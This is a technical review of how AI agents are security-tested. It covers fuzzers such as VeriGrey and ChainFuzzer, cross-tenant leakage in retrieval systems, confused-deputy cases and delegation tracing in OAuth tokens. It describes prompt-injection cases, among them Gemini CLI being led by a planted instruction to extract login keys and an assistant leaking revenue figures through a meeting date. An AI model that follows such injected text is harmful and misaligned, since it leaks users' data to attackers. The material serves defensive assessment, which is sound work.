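The VeriGrey evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems. It ran one campaign of at most 100 agent runs for each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 attack goals per campaign. The score is the share of goals that succeeded at least once, so it measures what a persistent tester can find. A single attempt would succeed less often.

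The code for AgentVigil, an earlier black-box fuzzer, was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a similar black-box tool. Their tool keeps every variant, changes each one once and does not use context bridging.

| Model | Black-box tool | VeriGrey | Difference in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 | 29% |
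| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the GPT-4.1 result as "33% additional efficacy". That figure is in percentage points and is the largest of the three. In each campaign, the same model both wrote the attacks and ran the agent, so the differences between rows may come from better attacks or weaker resistance. All three models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

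The comparison also measures only how well tool calls guide the search, not how useful they are as evidence that an attack worked. Both tools received the results of AgentDojo's hand-written checks for attack success, but someone testing a real endpoint often could not see whether an attack had worked.

Zhang and colleagues then tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with ten attack goals and a budget of 50 runs for each group of five. VeriGrey achieved nine goals and the black-box tool six. One of the three extra goals was to extract private login keys. In two early attempts, the agent tried to follow the planted instruction but failed. Each attempt used a new shell command, and a later attempt succeeded. A tester who saw only that no keys had leaked could not have distinguished the early attempts from refusals. The experimenters had approved all of the agent's actions in advance. A user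 who reviewed each command might have stopped some of the attacks.

In a third experiment, VeriGrey rewrote ten malicious add-ons for the personal assistant OpenClaw. One of the originals worked. After at most 20 runs per add-on, VeriGrey had working versions of all ten against Kimi K2.5, nine against Claude Opus 4.6 and eight against GPT-5.2. These models are newer than those in the earlier experiments. There was no black-box comparison, so the results can't show how much the tool calls helped. The experimenters had also chosen add-ons whose malicious behaviour would be visible in the agent's recorded steps.

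A stronger search can change how effective a defence appears. On a third of AgentDojo, repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the black-box tool's score from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. An assessor with only the black-box results would have recommended a defence that does little against a stronger attacker. Limiting the agent in advance to the tools its task needs reduced VeriGrey's score to 17.4%.

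### ChainFuzzer

VeriGrey rewards any new sequence of tool calls, whereas *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a suspected unsafe sequence and tries to make the agent follow it. It looks for flaws that arise when one tool's output becomes another's input. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download it, save it as a file and run the file. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they let code from a stranger's web page run on the user's machine.

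ChainFuzzer begins with the source code of the tools, which makes this stage closer to white-box than grey-box testing. It searches for calls to sensitive functions and keeps a tool only if the tool's input can influence the arguments of such a call. It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input. It links two tools if one returns a value that the other accepts, or writes a file or database record that the other can read. A language model removes combinations that no realistic task would need. From 998 tools in 20 open-source agent applications, ChainFuzzer found 199 with a reachable sensitive function and built 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

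In the next stage, a language model writes a request meant to lead the agent through the chain, and ChainFuzzer records a trace of the run, including the tools, arguments, results and errors. The model compares the trace with the intended chain to identify why the agent departed from it, for example because a file did not exist or the agent stopped to ask for permission. It then repairs only the part of the request related to that problem. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row, and it produced accepted requests for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains.

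Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts test data for an attack into either the user's request or outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses the data or weakens it, ChainFuzzer changes the data's form and tries again. The criteria for confirming a vulnerability depend on the sensitive function.

| Sensitive function | Vulnerabilities | What the check requires besides attacker-influenced input at the function |
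|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 121 | Nothing further |
| Network request | 97 | The destination is an internal address or a designated test target |
| Code execution | 79 | An observed effect of the test code |
| Database query | 45 | An observed effect, such as extra rows or a telltale error |
| Template rendering | 23 | An observed effect in the rendered output |

The 121 shell-command findings, a third of the total, therefore show that a call was executed but not what effect it had. An operating system that restricts the agent's permissions could still have blocked the command. To report one of these findings as a successful attack, an assessor would need to show what the command changed.

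Wu and colleagues report 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. Of these, 302 (82.74%) needed several tools. This is strong evidence that testing one tool at a time misses many vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence of how common multi-tool vulnerabilities are, because ChainFuzzer searches for chains. The 365 findings end at no more than 199 tools, so some tools account for several findings, and one repair may fix more than one vulnerability.

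In 225 cases, the attack came through the user's own request. Such an attack is serious when a stranger can use an agent on a company's server. If the agent runs on the user's own computer with their own permissions, the attack may not let them do anything they couldn't already do. The remaining 140 cases came through outside content and are a concern in both settings.

### How much of the gain comes from the trace

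Both papers switched off parts of their systems to measure what each part contributed. For VeriGrey, the black-box tool can stand in for a version with neither trace feedback nor context bridging. The four GPT-4.1 scores are then:

| | No trace feedback | Trace feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No context bridging | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Context bridging | 59.6% | 70.7% |

Trace feedback adds 6.3 points without context bridging and 11.1 points with it. Context bridging adds 21.9 points without trace feedback and 26.7 with it, although the paper gives the last figure as 25.8, which doesn't match its averages. The trace therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the 33-point gain, and better-written attacks account for the rest.

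Trace feedback accounts for a larger share of the improvement on attack goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, many of which take several steps. With context bridging on, feedback doubled the score on these goals from 21.6% to 43.3%. Without context bridging, the tool with feedback scored only 13.4%, compared with 11.3% for the black-box tool. Feedback evidently helps little until the planted text can persuade the agent to start pursuing the attack goal.

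ChainFuzzer's parts depend on one another even more. Without chain extraction, it found only 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number of single-tool findings. It found 96 without trace-guided repair and 132 without changes to the attack data. The three losses add up to more than twice the total found with all parts in place, so they don't measure each part's separate contribution.

In a sample of 200 chains, the first version of the request led the agent through the whole chain in 27.05% of runs, and the version repaired using the trace did so in 95.45%. This difference doesn't isolate the trace's contribution, because the repaired requests had several attempts and the first versions had only one. To isolate it, Wu and colleagues would have had to let the language model rewrite each request equally often without seeing the trace. VeriGrey's comparison is cleaner in this respect because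 every version had the same limit of 100 runs.

In another sample, changing the attack data raised the success rate from 18.2% to 88.6%. Wu and colleagues drew that sample from vulnerabilities ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, often with the help of such changes, so the rate for newly found chains is probably lower than 88.6%.

Later systems use the trace for more than checking whether a sequence is new. Novelty can mislead a search, because an agent that opens irrelevant files also produces new sequences. TrajRed, the testing method in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), scores how far a run has progressed along a known harmful path, for example three steps out of four. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps the best attack found so far in each of many categories, together with its recorded steps. *FLARE* (2026) applies coverage feedback to groups of agents and also finds ordinary failures,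 such as agents that speak out of turn or repeat finished work.

A tester who wants to use an operator's existing traces in this way should first check which fields they contain. OpenTelemetry's default settings provide tool names, which are enough to detect a new tool or a new order of tools. VeriGrey's record also includes the arguments. Without them, the attempts on Gemini CLI's login keys would have looked like repeated calls to the same shell tool, and the search could have discarded the attempts that were getting closer to succeeding.

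## Retrieved documents as evidence of access-control failures

In the Alder request, the search returned a private Birch document, but the answer contained nothing from it. The trace shows a failure before the answer, but it doesn't show that Birch's data leaked to Alder. A tester can describe the failure accurately by stating the last step the document reached.

### Searched, retrieved, placed in the input, disclosed

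An application searches a document when a query covers the collection that contains it. The application retrieves the document when the store returns one of the document's chunks. It places the chunk in the model's input when it adds the chunk's text to a prompt, and it discloses the content when the answer conveys it to the user.

The retrieval span can show the first two events, and the messages of the next model call can show the third. An application may retrieve twenty chunks and pass only five to the model, so the retrieval span alone doesn't prove that the model received a particular chunk. Disclosure is the hardest event to establish, because a model can convey a fact without copying any of the document's words.

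Research papers often don't distinguish between these events. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation and found that few state which form of leakage they protect against.

The difference between what an application retrieves and what its answers reveal can be large. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) tested applications that combine an ordinary search with a knowledge graph, a network that links documents to the people, companies and systems they mention. The search respected permissions, but the application then followed links from a permitted document to a shared name, such as a supplier, and from there to other organizations' documents without checking permissions again. Of 350 ordinary questions about 1,000 synthetic documents, 334 (95.4%) put at least one forbidden item in the model's input.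 A separate measure of contamination in the answers was at most 0.32 across three models.

The share of questions with forbidden input was 69.5% on real emails from the energy company Enron and 8.5% on company filings, where the groups had fewer names in common. Checking permissions on every item from the graph reduced the share to zero on all three collections. In a trace of the unprotected version, a tester would find the forbidden documents only on a span for the graph step or in the model's input, not on the search span.

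### Why unauthorized retrieval is already a failure

Suppose a Birch chunk reaches the model on an Alder request and the answer reveals nothing. The argument that access control has nevertheless failed runs as follows:

1. The operator has promised to keep Birch's private documents from Alder's users.
2. Only a permission check outside the model can reliably keep that promise.
3. On this request, a Birch chunk got past the last such check.
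4. The protection therefore failed, and the clean answer depended on what the model happened to write.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the second premise, which an operator might dispute on the grounds that they can tell the model to withhold other customers' data or filter its answers. In the experiment, models received protected documents, and a filter removed any eight-word sequence copied from them. The filter stopped long verbatim copying completely, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply still recovered hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, 3.3% of them after one question and 48.3% after three. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one might resist better, but the result shows why one answer that leaks nothing is weak evidence that the next won't leak.

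The finding should get a lower severity than a disclosure because no Alder user learned anything about Birch, but that doesn't show that the control worked. Harm can also occur outside the answer, as the stray email in the Alder request shows. The Birch text may also have gone to an outside model provider and, with content capture on, into a trace store that people without access to Birch's files can read.

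The argument doesn't apply to a chunk that the application fetches but discards before calling the model. Some applications do this on purpose, so before judging a retrieval span, a tester has to know where the application checks permissions.

### Where the permission check sits

An operator can control access to documents by giving each customer a separate index, filtering by permission in the database query, filtering the results after the search, or instructing the model to withhold what the user isn't allowed to see. The same retrieval span can be harmless or a serious finding, depending on which design the operator uses.

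| Place of the check | Trace of an Alder request when the check works | Trace when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate index per customer | The data source is `alder-docs` | The data source is `birch-docs` |
| Filter in the database query | Only permitted documents on the retrieval span | Birch documents on the retrieval span |
| Filter after the search | Birch documents may be on the retrieval span but are absent from the model's input | Birch text in the model's input |
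| Instruction to the model | Birch text in the model's input but not in the answer | Birch content in the answer |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate collections as the strongest isolation, though each boundary adds storage and complexity. Most stores natively support a filter in the query, but it is brittle when policies change because each change affects every chunk. The book rates filtering after the search as the weakest of the three, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunk and a single faulty filter would let it reach the model. In its example, a claims officer may see claim 4471 but not 4472. The system filters in the query and again after the search, and keeps the most restricted files in separate collections.

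An instruction to the model offers less protection than any of them. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorization must be deterministic and external to the language model. A design that relies on an instruction puts forbidden text in the model's input even when it works as intended, so an assessor can report the design without waiting for a bad answer.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes a newer approach that builds the access policy into the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search compares. A trace of such a system may contain no filter to inspect, in which case the tester has to rely on the retrieved documents as evidence.

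A cache can expose one user's data to another even when the access check is correct. In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues give the example of two users who both ask "What is my recent project status?" If the application looks up saved results by the question's text alone, the second user may receive the first user's results. The trace might then contain no new search, so a tester should look for a cache hit and compare the user who created the entry with the one who received it.

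### Database checks and learned filters

Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval-augmented generation. Of these studies, 26 mainly measured whether a system blocked forbidden documents or questions. They conclude that checks early in the process are much safer than late ones, and that fixed rules in a database work better than filters that infer permissions from language.

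*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) provides some of the evidence for database checks. In a simulation of 1,000 queries, a system that applied its customer filter in application code leaked on two (0.2%), while one that put the condition in the database query leaked on none. The 0.2% reflects the filter bugs that Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate, so it is not an estimate of how often real applications leak. The customer condition in their sample query is part of the query text, so a developer could leave it out. A rule attached to the database table would protect against this mistake.

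Learned filters have performed less well. ARBITER, an AI-driven filter for user roles, had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 penalizes both missed and mistaken blocks. Another learned filter, designed for confidential company material, caught only 74.35% of cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about. Assessors testing a learned filter should therefore include questions that describe a confidential subject without naming it.

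Database checks depend on correct labels. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the permission labels and let unlabelled documents through, verbatim copying of protected text reappeared at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. They also cite Thornton's work to show that graph defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are wrong. Thornton reports no leaks with up to 5% of sensitivity labels wrong, but that test did not alter the customer labels, which provide most of the protection.

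### A test with two users and planted documents

A tester can look for these failures by giving the same application two test customers, T1 and T2, each with one user account.

1. Upload documents on similar subjects to both accounts. Put a long random string and an invented fact in each one, such as a renewal price, and record the identifiers the application assigns. If the operator agrees, leave the permission label off one document.
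2. Ask each user about their own documents. If T2's user can't retrieve T2's file, a failure to retrieve it from T1's account proves nothing.
3. Ask T1's user about T2's documents, and the reverse. Include ordinary questions, questions with an instruction to ignore access rules, and questions the other user has just asked, which may be in a cache.
4. Export the traces. Search the model's input and the answers for the random strings, and read the answers for the invented facts in other words.
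5. Match every retrieved document with the permissions in force at that moment.

The final step is to match retrieval records with document permissions. Zhang and colleagues recommend logs that link the user, the query and the document identifier, so that an operator can compare each retrieval with the document's access list. The permissions may be in the document store, in the system the files came from, or in a separate service such as OpenFGA, where an application writes permission records during normal operation.

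The retrieval time is essential to the join. Suppose an Alder user's search at 10:02 returned four documents, and the tester runs the join the next day.

| Document | Permission at 10:02 | Permission the next day | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `help-12` | Everyone | Everyone | Authorized |
| `doc-5521` | Birch only | Birch only | Unauthorized |
| `doc-6010` | Alder and Birch | Birch only, because sharing ended at 11:00 | Authorized, but looks like a leak the next day |
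| `doc-7044` | Birch only | Alder only, because the store gave a deleted file's identifier to a new Alder file | Unauthorized, but looks harmless the next day |

The tester therefore needs the history of permissions as well as the current list. An application may also reuse identifiers for different text, especially if it numbers chunks by position and renumbers them after an update. Including a version number or a hash (a short code calculated from the text) in the retrieval record would show which text the identifier referred to at the time.

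Stale permissions can also cause the application to allow retrievals it should block. Many stores keep a copy of each document's permissions beside its chunks. If Birch revoked Alder's access to a document at 9:50 but the copy was not updated until 10:10, a check at 10:02 would run correctly and still allow the retrieval. A join against the source system would show the failure, but a join against the store's copy would not. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between related updates in their test system. An operator who copies permissions once a night could have a gap of many hours.

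Even an accurate join doesn't check whether the official permissions are correct. If an employee accidentally shared a salary file with the whole company, the join will mark every retrieval of it as authorized. The join also assumes that the search ran with the permissions of the user named in the trace.

### Cross-tenant leakage rate

A tenant is a customer or department that shares an application with others. A cross-tenant probe is a question from one tenant aimed at another's documents. The cross-tenant leakage rate is the share of these probes that return at least one unauthorized chunk, so a probe that returns five counts once. If the application filters after the search, the tester should count only the chunks that pass the filter and report the discarded ones separately.

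In a hypothetical test, tenant T1's user sends 300 probes. Six of them retrieve a chunk belonging to tenant T2, and one of the six answers discloses T2's renewal price. The cross-tenant leakage rate is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, and the visible disclosure rate is 1 ÷ 300, or about 0.3%.

In this example, the traces show six failures and also their cause, since all six chunks came from files that an old import tool had uploaded without an owner label. A tester with access only to the endpoint would have found one bad answer and might have blamed the model. Changing the model's instructions would not have fixed the files, but with the traces the operator can find them and add the missing labels.

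A rate from 300 probes is imprecise. If the probes were a random sample of such questions, the 95% confidence interval around 2% would run from about 0.9% to 4.3%. A retest with no leaks in 300 probes would still be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%, so the tester should also check directly that every file now has an owner.

### The multitenant retrieval study

The rate comes from *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), which tested OGX, an open-source framework for running agents on shared infrastructure. Arceo and Narsing created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and made the subjects overlap.

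The two-by-two design varied whether the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls ran in the client (the program on the user's side) or on the server, and whether a permission gate protected retrieval. The gate compared the user's attributes, such as team and role, with those of the document store and its chunks, once before the search and again on the results.

Each of the four configurations received 300 authorized questions, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 injection probes. The injection probes involved telling the system to ignore its instructions, impersonating someone with more authority, claiming to be debugging, or trying to manipulate the conversation's context.

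| Configuration | Loop | Gate | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Client | No | 100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| B | Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| C | Server | No | At least 98% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| D | Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The gate accounted for the difference in the cross-tenant probe results, and the location of the loop had little effect. These figures are all counts of retrieved chunks, not of disclosures in answers. The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to respond.

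Without the gate, injection probes caused leaks less often than plain questions. A search engine ranks text by relevance and doesn't follow instructions, so a command to ignore the rules doesn't help the attacker at this stage and may make the query a poorer match for the documents. The gate's perfect score against injection was also expected, because the gate doesn't use the prompt's wording.

Configurations B and D scored the same but don't offer the same protection. B relies on the client to call the gated search. Arceo and Narsing point out that a compromised client could call an ungated one instead, which would return the system to configuration A. Traces from an uncompromised client can't rule this out, so a tester should try to call the search interface directly, with T1's credentials and without the filter.

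The near-total leakage without a gate doesn't estimate leakage in real products, because those configurations had no isolation and the probes targeted documents known to exist. In another of the study's tests, which used artificial embeddings, ungated retrieval leaked on 52% of queries. The 0% result assumes that the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, that ownership labels are correct and never change, and that the store applies its filters correctly. A real deployment may not meet these assumptions, so an assessment has to test them.

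Liu and colleagues cite Arceo and Narsing's study as evidence for filtering inside the database. But its main experiment used sqlite-vec, which Arceo and Narsing say cannot do this, and the gate filtered chunks after the search. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Namboothiri in which retrieving text before checking permissions exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Both results can be correct if Namboothiri counted what the store returned to the application and Arceo and Narsing counted what remained after filtering.

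Filtering after the search can also remove most of the useful results. Recall at five, the share of relevant material that appears in the top five results, fell from 1.000 with 100 chunks to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000, because other tenants' chunks filled the list of candidates. Recall was inversely proportional to the size of the collection, which suggests a worst case in which every added chunk looked equally relevant. In a trace, this would appear as a retrieval span full of other customers' documents, followed by a model call with few documents or none. An operator who sees the resulting poor answers may be tempted to loosen the filter.

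### Several recipients with different permissions

*Position*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, describes a case where checking the user's permissions isn't enough because someone else reads the answer. Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on that day of the month. The assistant finds "$7 million" in Alice's mailbox and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and approves the draft, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

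Alice was allowed to read every document the assistant retrieved, so checking those documents against her permissions would reveal no violation. Searching the answer for the revenue figure or a planted string would also miss the leak.

Bhatt and colleagues propose participant-aware access control, under which the application may give the model a document only if everyone involved in the interaction has permission to read it. If Alice's email also goes to Charlie, then Charlie needs permission too. If the assistant is working in a shared file, everyone who can read that file needs permission. When a document fails this check, an assistant that shows Alice its drafts must get her explicit consent to use the document, and one that sends mail by itself must leave it out.

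The rule would stop Bob's attack however he encoded the figure, because the model would never receive the figure. It would also restrict legitimate work. An outside customer has permission to read almost none of a company's files, so an assistant replying to that customer would have little material to use or would often have to ask for consent. Someone who gets many such requests may start to approve them without reading them.

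To test for this kind of failure, an assessor needs the user's identity and the list of recipients, which for an email is in the tool call's arguments. The assessor checks whether every recipient has permission to read each document in the model's input. If Alice adds Charlie after the assistant has written the draft, the check before the model call did not include Charlie, and the assessor should repeat the test with the recipients of the message Alice actually sent.

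## Whose authority an agent used and whether a check was made

The document store in the Alder example released a Birch file to the support assistant. To explain that failure, a tester has to know whether the store checked the employee's permissions or the assistant's own. Similarly, the tester has to know whether any software checked whether the assistant was allowed to send the stray email for that employee.

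### Users, agents and service accounts

The user is the person whose request starts the work. An agent that calls other services for the user has to identify itself to them. It often uses a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own credentials and permissions.

Delegation is the authority that a user or service gives an agent to act on their behalf. In re-delegation, the agent passes some of that authority to another agent, for example when a support assistant asks a mail agent to send a message.

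*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may perform a particular action. A valid credential is enough only for authentication. The company that runs the agent can also set its own limits, so an action the user has permission for may still break the company's rules.

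### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own wider permissions for someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a company's assistant that has access to the personnel database because it performs administrative tasks. An employee without access to the database asks the assistant to show all employee salaries. The assistant queries the database with its own credential, the database accepts it, and the employee receives the salaries.

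*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem by four conditions: the user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. A trace can show the request and the database query. To establish who had which permissions, the tester also needs the access policy in force at the time of the query. If the query read salaries, for example, the database's log may look normal because the account that ran it had permission to read them.

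*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies the term more broadly, to any case where injected text manipulates an agent into using legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose. In the Alder request, the search meets the narrow definition, since the assistant could read Birch's document and the employee could not. The email probably meets only the broad one, because the employee was presumably free to email their own name and account number to anyone. A finding is clearer if it states who lacked which permission.

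The deputy can also act for another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a more privileged agent to act for it. The privileged agent may accept the request as legitimate, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. The privileged agent's spans would show an authorized action, and the tester would have to find out who asked for it.

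### How token exchange names both parties

OAuth is a widely used set of standards for giving software limited access to a service. The software presents a token, which often contains fields, called claims, about who is asking and what they may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a way to exchange one token for another. An agent can use it to identify both its user and itself:

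1. The agent sends an authorization server the user's token and its own token, and can name the service it wants to call.
2. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy.
3. If the policy permits, the server issues a new token. The `sub` claim identifies the user, the `act` claim identifies the agent, and a `scope` claim can limit what the agent may do.
4. The agent presents the new token to the service, which can apply rules about both parties and log both names.

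Jones and colleagues call it delegation when an agent identifies both itself and the user it acts for. If the agent sends only the user's token, the result is impersonation, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. The method would therefore determine whether the mail provider's log of the Alder email could identify the agent separately from the user.

| How the assistant gets access | Identity in the token | What the mail provider can log |
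|---|---|---|
| Its own service account | The assistant | The assistant sent an email, with no user named |
| Exchange with the employee's token only | The employee | The employee sent an email, with no agent named |
| Exchange with both tokens | The employee in `sub`, the assistant in `act` | The assistant sent an email for the employee |

The impersonation entry is the most misleading, because an investigator could take it as evidence that the employee wrote the message. The delegation entry helps only if the provider copies the `act` claim into its log.

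After re-delegation, the token can contain the whole chain. If the support assistant had passed the job to a mail agent, `act` would name the mail agent, and a nested `act` claim would name the assistant. The service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the assistant's name in the chain doesn't prove that anyone checked its permissions.

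A token can also remain valid after the permission behind it is withdrawn. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the assistant gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and Alder withdraws the employee's access at 10:15, the assistant can still act at 10:30 unless the operator has arranged to pass the withdrawal on. The log will then contain a valid token with the right names. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that permission changes interrupt agents mid-task.

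Assessors can't assume that a token names both the agent and the party whose authority it used. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026), an individual's draft, says that existing standards represent actors inconsistently and that companies fall back on their own conventions. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the July 2026 authorization rules for MCP tie each token to one server but don't record delegation from one agent to another.

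### Why a trace cannot settle which delegation an action belonged to

Even a token that names both the user and the agent may not identify the task. If an employee gives the assistant two tasks at once, the tokens for both tasks can contain the same two names.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary traces and audit logs cannot, in general, be used to determine which delegation an action belonged to. They reason that a trace records causes, while a delegation is a grant of authority that may last for days. One delegation can cover many unconnected traces, for example when an agent retries a step the next morning, and a single trace can contain actions under several delegations.

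The proposition says that two different assignments of actions to delegations can produce exactly the same records. In symbols:

- *E* is the set of recorded events, *C* the causal links between them, and *A* the attributes on each event. None of these attributes identifies a delegation.
- *D* is the set of delegations.
- *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* is the true assignment. It contains the pair (*d*, *e*) when event *e* ran under delegation *d*.
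- *F* is the act of recording, which keeps the events, links and attributes and drops the assignment: *F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *A*).

There are then two assignments *R* ≠ *R′* for which *F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *R*) = *F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *R′*).

The proof needs only two events and two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Let *R* assign a group of events *S*, neither empty nor the whole set, to *d*₁ and the rest to *d*₂. Let *R′* do the same with a different such group *S′*. The assignments differ, but *F* drops the assignment, so the records are identical. Nobody who has only the records can tell which assignment is true.

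Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events from one agent acting under two overlapping delegations. The agent uses Drive (a file store), Slack (a chat service) and Confluence (a company wiki).

| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by tool | Another possible assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Drive: read *r*₁ | A | *d*₁ | *d*₁ | *d*₁ |
| *e*₂ | Slack: read *r*₂ | B | *d*₂ | *d*₂ | *d*₂ |
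| *e*₃ | Drive: read *r*₃ | A | *d*₁ | *d*₁ | *d*₁ |
| *e*₄ | Confluence: read *r*₄ | B | *d*₂ | *d*₂ | *d*₂ |
| *e*₅ | Slack: post *r*₅ | B | *d*₂ | *d*₂ | *d*₁ |
| *e*₆ | Drive: write *r*₆ | A | *d*₁ | *d*₁ | *d*₂ |

The paper offers the assignments by trace and by tool as competing explanations, but they are the same because every Drive event is in trace A and every other event is in trace B. Replacing either with a different assignment, such as the one in the last column, makes the example work.

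The difference matters if *r*₁ is a confidential file. Under the assignment by trace, the delegation that read *r*₁ then wrote another Drive file. Under the assignment in the last column, it posted to Slack and may have exposed the file's contents there. Six events can be assigned to two delegations, each covering at least one event, in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways, and the records are consistent with all of them.

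The proposition follows almost directly from its assumption that no attribute identifies the delegation. In practice, other attributes often narrow the choice. The assignment is obvious if the two delegations come from different users and each event records the user, or if only one delegation was active at the time. It is harder when one user gives the same agent two overlapping tasks. The proposition rules out certainty in that case, though a good guess may still be possible.

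### Four requirements, and why a session identifier falls short

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if an investigator can find every event under a delegation, including events under its re-delegations, without guessing from times. They derive four requirements:

1. Every event carries a delegation identifier that remains the same across traces.
2. The records keep authority separate from causes, so a delegation may span several traces and a trace may contain several delegations.
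3. Each re-delegation records its parent, so that one query can collect a delegation and everything that descends from it.
4. Different tools describe actions and resources in common terms. The minimum vocabulary is read, write, share and invoke.

Many operators already put a session or task identifier on their events, but it may not link all the events of one delegation. Suppose an Alder employee asks the assistant to send a weekly summary of open tickets. The assistant starts session 1 and hands the email to a mail agent, which opens session 2 on another server. The mail provider is down, so the mail agent tries again the next morning in session 3. The session identifiers don't show that sessions 2 and 3 descend from session 1. An operator could keep one identifier throughout and add a parent field, but that would turn the session identifier into a delegation identifier.

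A `delegation_id` field is unreliable if agents can write any value to it, because a compromised agent can then attribute its actions to someone else's task. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway between agents and tools. The gateway creates or validates each identifier, ties it to an authenticated user, and records the tool and action. It marks calls that arrive without a delegation as unbound, so investigators don't mistake a missing value for an action without delegated authority.

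### How well traces and time windows recover delegations

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how well delegations can be reconstructed from existing records. They ran three kinds of work 3,000 times each: parallel reads across several tools, jobs that agents re-delegate to other agents, and tasks with many retries. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace identifier.

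The study compared three methods of grouping events. The trace method uses trace identifiers and falls back on session or task identifiers. The time-window method groups events that occur close together, using the best of three windows (5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes). The hybrid method combines trace or session groups with the time window, user, agent and tool. It resembles current practice in security monitoring.

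Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the records, so 1 is the best score. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method put in that delegation's group. The figures are medians, except for the recall figures in brackets, which are 5th percentiles.

| Work | Measure | Trace | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
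| Re-delegation | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

The paper's text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but its results table lists both under the time window. B1 and B2 stand for session identifiers and free-form delegation labels in an earlier passage, but for the time window and the hybrid in the experiment. The experiment did not test session identifiers on their own, so the paper's case against them is based on argument rather than test results.

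The clearest result is the trace method's low recall. For parallel reads, the method recovered only 6% of a typical delegation's events, which were spread over 35 causally unconnected groups. For tasks with retries, a typical delegation was spread over 55 groups. An assessor who treats one trace as one task could therefore miss nearly everything the agent did. The method's ambiguity was still 1, so an unambiguous grouping can be wrong.

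The hybrid's perfect recall is much less informative, because Mishra and Sharad don't report precision, the share of events in a group that belong there. A method that put every event of the day into one group would also have a recall of 1. The ambiguity scores are also hard to interpret, because ambiguity by definition depends only on the records, yet the scores differ between methods applied to the same records.

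The re-delegation test was motivated by the problem of agents on different systems leaving separate traces. But each delegation in the test produced a single connected trace, so the results can't show how badly the methods fail in that case.

The gateway scores 1 on both measures for the calls it handles. The setup guarantees this, because the gateway assigns the identifiers and also recorded the correct answers for the simulation.

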